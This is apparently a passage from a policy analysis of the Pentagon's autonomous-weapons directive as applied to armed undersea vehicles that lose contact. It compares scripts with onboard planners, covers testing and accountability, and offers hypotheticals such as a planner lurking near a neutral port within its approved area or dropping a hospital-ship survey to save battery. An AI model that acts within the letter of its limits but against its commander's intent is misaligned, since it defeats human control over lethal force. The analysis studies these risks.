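Small wording changes between the 2012 and 2023 editions of the directive matter for a vehicle out of contact. The 2012 edition required a weapon to complete its attacks in a timeframe consistent with its commander's intentions, and the 2023 edition adds a geographic area and other limits. A weapon that could not comply had to "seek" an operator's input before continuing under the 2012 edition, but must "obtain" it under the 2023 edition. A vehicle that transmits a request and receives no reply has sought input without obtaining it. The 2023 edition also loosens the standard for testing and training, which must now provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons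 will behave in these ways rather than "ensure" that they do.

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive again within 90 days, by 3 September. He also ordered yearly reviews, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes as the first fixed revision cycle in the directive's history. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new edition by early December 2026, so the 2023 text still applies.

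The Pentagon's thinking may be changing faster than the directive. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine. The revision refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Neither arrangement would work for a submerged vehicle that nobody can monitor.

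### Stopping when nobody can answer

The directive's general principle is that people must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot.

The directive requires a weapon to complete an engagement, or attack on a target, within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". A vehicle out of contact must therefore end the attack or surface to ask for input, and the target would probably be gone by the time an answer came.

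Under the rule, the vehicle must end the attack but may continue its mission, such as a search or a survey. Once it has fired a torpedo, whether it can stop the attack depends on what the torpedo can do.

Stopping is more complicated for an armed vehicle than for a survey vehicle. If it floats to the surface and waits, whoever finds it also finds its weapon. Recovery can be slow, and the damaged glider Redwing drifted for four months before anyone picked it up. The department requires stronger protection against tampering when an outsider could do more harm with the weapon, but it leaves designers to decide where a stopped vehicle should go.

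To stop at the right moment, the vehicle must also detect that it is outside its limits. Time is easy to check with a good clock, but position is harder. Autosub2's position estimate was off by about 400 metres after a trip of about 50 km. If the error grew in proportion to distance, it would reach 8 km after 1,000 km. To be sure of staying inside a square area 20 km on each side, the vehicle would then have to keep 8 km from every edge, which leaves a square 4 km on each side, or 4% of the area. A better navigation system or a GPS fix would shrink this margin, but choosing between a script and a planner would not change it.

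A vehicle that stops whenever it is in doubt will also miss attacks that its commander wanted. Suppose an order sets five conditions, and the vehicle confirms each one nine times out of ten when it holds. If the errors are independent, the vehicle attacks in only 59% of the cases where all five hold (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The department wants to reduce unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it states that this does not mean never attacking.

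### Scripts, modified plans and planners with a weapon

The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator selects the targets, not by how the weapons plan. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular flotilla, but not a type of ship.

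Under the directive, a script that orders a vehicle to attack any submarine of a given class in a given area makes the vehicle an autonomous weapon, even though people have read every line. A planner that works out its own route to one ship selected by an operator could be part of a semi-autonomous weapon. Three senior officials would have to approve the scripted weapon before formal development and again before fielding, while the weapon with the planner would go through ordinary approval.

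A script can contain the engagement rule almost directly. It might allow the vehicle to fire only in area A, between days 5 and 9, and at a target that matches a set description. If any of these conditions fails, the vehicle disables the weapon. Glider teams could use time limits on scripts to keep routes current. On an armed vehicle, a time limit would restrict how long a commander's decision stays in force.

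If permission to fire lapses seven days after the last contact and a ceasefire begins at a random moment in that period, the vehicle is still permitted to attack for three and a half more days on average, and for almost seven at worst. A one-day limit cuts the average to half a day, but the vehicle must then make contact every day to stay useful, which may reveal it. A reasonable compromise is to let permission to fire lapse sooner than the rest of the script, since listening for ships on outdated orders does much less harm than sinking them.

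When software may modify an approved plan, the safest policy is to let it drop an attack, since that is a way of stopping, but never add one. Dropping other tasks can still be dangerous. Suppose the plan is to survey the ships in area A to check for a hospital ship, and then attack. If the operator entered the survey as a separate task, the method of Harris and colleagues could drop it to save battery and keep the attack. The operator can prevent this by recording that the attack depends on the survey, but has to think to do so.

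A planner with fixed limits on force can choose its route and the order of its tasks, while separate software blocks any shot outside the permitted area, time or target type. But the directive requires consistency with what the commander intended, and these limits capture only part of that. A commander might approve an area 50 km long while picturing an attack in the open water at its northern end. The planner might instead wait beside a neutral port at the southern end, still inside the approved area, because more traffic there gives it a better chance of finding a target.

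Before formal development, the reviewing officials also have to verify that the logic for selecting targets accounts for risks to non-targets, as the commander and operator intend. This is hard to verify for a planner that can wait anywhere in a large area. Its designers could add further limits, such as a minimum distance from ports, each of which would make the part of the plan that involves force more like a script. A sensible design would probably let a planner decide how the vehicle moves and leave the use of force to fixed orders.

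Self-defence weapons need the full senior review under either design, because no operator can supervise a vehicle that is out of contact. The directive's 2023 edition exempts weapons that defend uncrewed vessels against equipment, as opposed to people, but only if an operator supervises the weapon and can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in an urgent case, but this waiver does not cover the rule about stopping.

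### Testing each design

The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, along with an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". The tests put scripted plans at a disadvantage, because an enemy who learns that a vehicle fires only inside one area and during one week can stay outside the area or wait until the week is over. An onboard planner is harder for the enemy to predict, for much the same reason that it is harder to review.

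Each design leaves testers a different amount to work through:

| Design | What people can list before launch | What tests have to cover as well |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Every order and every exit from it | How triggers interact, and whether the vehicle recognises areas and targets |
| Approved plan with changes | The original plan and the prepared fragments | The combinations that the software may assemble |
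| Planner with fixed limits on force | The limits and the planner's rules | What the planner does inside the limits |

After a software change, testers must look for new operating states (the system's status at a given moment) and may have to test each one. If the change affects which state can follow which, they may have to repeat the operational test of the whole weapon.

This fits a scripted vehicle well if each mission counts as an order and not as new software. Otherwise every new mission could require a full test. The same reading leaves a gap for a planner, which can write a new plan every day without any change to its software. Testers could close part of the gap by describing the vehicle in a few broad states, such as transit, search, ready to fire and stopped. The list of states would be as short for a planner as for a script, and the tests could concentrate on whatever moves the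 vehicle into "ready to fire".

The directive gives no figure for "sufficient confidence". To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one mission in 1,000 ends in an unintended attack, testers would have to run about 3,000 missions with no unintended attack. At three weeks each, those missions would take about 173 years of vehicle time. The department allows modelling and simulation, and any of these designs would depend on them. The small program that enforces limits on force is the easiest part to test, because engineers can send it millions of commands on a bench and check that it blocks the right ones. But a bench test does not check whether the position and the target description reaching the program are correct.

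The department also wants proof that people can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. However fast engineers write a correction, it can't take effect on a vehicle that is out of contact until the next contact. A corrected script needs a check of the changed orders, but a corrected planning model needs wider retesting because it could alter many plans.

Monitoring is delayed in the same way. The programme that owns a weapon must watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more tests. For a submerged vehicle, this mostly means reading its logs after it returns, and a lost vehicle provides none. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, of officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the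 projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment. The survey concerned a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not this directive, and nothing indicates that any of the projects was an undersea vehicle. The result is still a poor sign, because monitoring is harder under water.

### Answering for what nobody foresaw

The directive makes the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons responsible for using them with care and within the law of war. Nguyen and Horowitz assess the 2026 memorandum, which likewise places accountability for military AI in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Neither the directive nor the memorandum specifies how much of a weapon's conduct a commander has to foresee.

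Brutzman and his colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School hold that responsibility requires foresight. They base this view on vicarious liability, the legal principle that one person can be liable for what another does on his or her behalf. They also hold that whoever decides to launch a lethal vehicle is liable for its later actions, even unforeseen ones. The two claims are compatible if commanders have a duty to foresee what a vehicle will do before they launch it. Under that duty, a commander who cannot tell what a vehicle will do is at fault for launching it, whatever happens afterwards.

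The argument for delegation starts from mission command, under which a captain who loses contact may choose another route or target to achieve what the admiral wanted. The admiral can answer for the captain's choices, even unforeseen ones, because he or she chose a competent officer and made the purpose clear. If that is enough for a crewed ship, a commander might fairly answer for an onboard planner chosen and instructed with the same care.

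The argument depends on whether a planner resembles such a captain. The school's group says a commander needs a subordinate who is qualified for the task, understands and acknowledges the order, and recognises how the task is going. A planner can qualify through trials. It can also acknowledge an order in a limited way, as when Woodrow and colleagues' planner rejected a goal that needed more energy than the vehicle had. Like a script, it depends on the vehicle's sensors to recognise how the task is going.

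The comparison with a trusted captain fails because a planner lacks a captain's understanding. Suppose a captain ordered to sink a particular supply ship finds it picking up survivors from a ferry. The captain would hold fire even if the orders did not mention ferries. A planner or a script would attack unless someone had written a rule that covers rescues. The ability to find new ways to reach a target does not help a planner judge whether the commander would still want the attack. The analogy therefore supports letting software choose routes and timings, but does little to support letting it choose whom to attack.

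Before launch, a commander can test an onboard planner in thousands of simulated situations, far more than would be practical with a human captain. But every vehicle with the same software has the same faults, so a flaw in the planner can affect more vessels than one captain's bad judgement.

Robert Sparrow and Ronald Arkin agree that a robot cannot be held accountable for what it does, but they draw opposite conclusions about using lethal robots. Sparrow, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues from the law on conduct in war that this lack of accountability makes using them inherently unethical. Arkin argues that if a machine can make a lethal decision more reliably than a person, it is unethical not to use the machine.

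Sparrow's objection applies more strongly to a planner that chooses targets than to a narrow script, because with a script an identifiable person picked the area, the time and the kind of target. It still applies in part to the script, since that person never saw the ship that the vehicle attacked. Arkin's argument depends on a comparison of error rates that someone would have to measure for undersea weapons. It also supports better target recognition more than it supports planning, and a scripted vehicle can carry the same recognition software, so the argument gives little reason to prefer the planner.

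### Unarmed tasks and behaviours accepted in advance

One option is to keep vehicles without human control out of attacks. Landreth and Pfau, two US Navy officers writing in a personal capacity, take this position in a study of how many sailors the navy's next attack submarine would need to run undersea vehicles. They assume that attacks will continue to need a person supervising each vehicle continuously. One operator could direct up to three vehicles in a coordinated search or a scan of a minefield, and up to 18 in tasks that need no human input. They limit the tasks without human input to "shaping operations", meaning activities that use no explosives or other kinetic force.

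Their model shows why a navy might accept limiting unsupervised vehicles to non-kinetic tasks. With eight vehicles and four crews, the submarine's vehicles scan 240 miles a day if each crew supervises one vehicle, and 659 if each can supervise three. Removing human supervision doesn't increase that distance, but it cuts the crews needed from four to two. The model measures only scanning, so it doesn't measure what a navy loses by giving up unsupervised attacks. It also assumes the limit to non-kinetic tasks rather than deriving it. Its unsupervised vehicles can still receive commands, which a vehicle far from its submarine often cannot.

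The limit is stricter than the directive, which permits autonomous attacks after review. Some vehicles that meet the limit would still fall under the directive, because it also covers non-kinetic force. A vehicle that jams a ship's equipment is still a weapon, but it needs no senior review if it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

An industry proposal would let commanders approve a vehicle's behaviours in advance. UDT's *Agile autonomy AUV-led protection of CUI* (2026) summarises a session by Verineia Codrean of the company Euroatlas at an undersea defence conference on 14 April 2026. CUI stands for critical undersea infrastructure, such as cables and pipelines. According to the summary, the session offers commanders a matrix for accepting "autonomy behaviours and mission templates" into regular tasking, along with measures such as cost per hour of surveillance. These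 are the speaker's claims, and the summary does not include the matrix's contents or any test results. The session was about surveillance, so the vehicles may well be outside the directive.

The idea could still help with armed vehicles. A template might fix the sequence of tasks and leave blanks for the area, depth and dates, each with a permitted range. Testers would try the template across those ranges once, and a commander could then fill in the blanks without a new test each time. This would also help testers distinguish a new order from new software. A planner could choose among accepted templates, and the commander would know every kind of task it might start, though not the sequence. Joining two accepted templates can still produce behavior that nobody tested, as Autosub3's headroom rule and waypoint list did under the ice.
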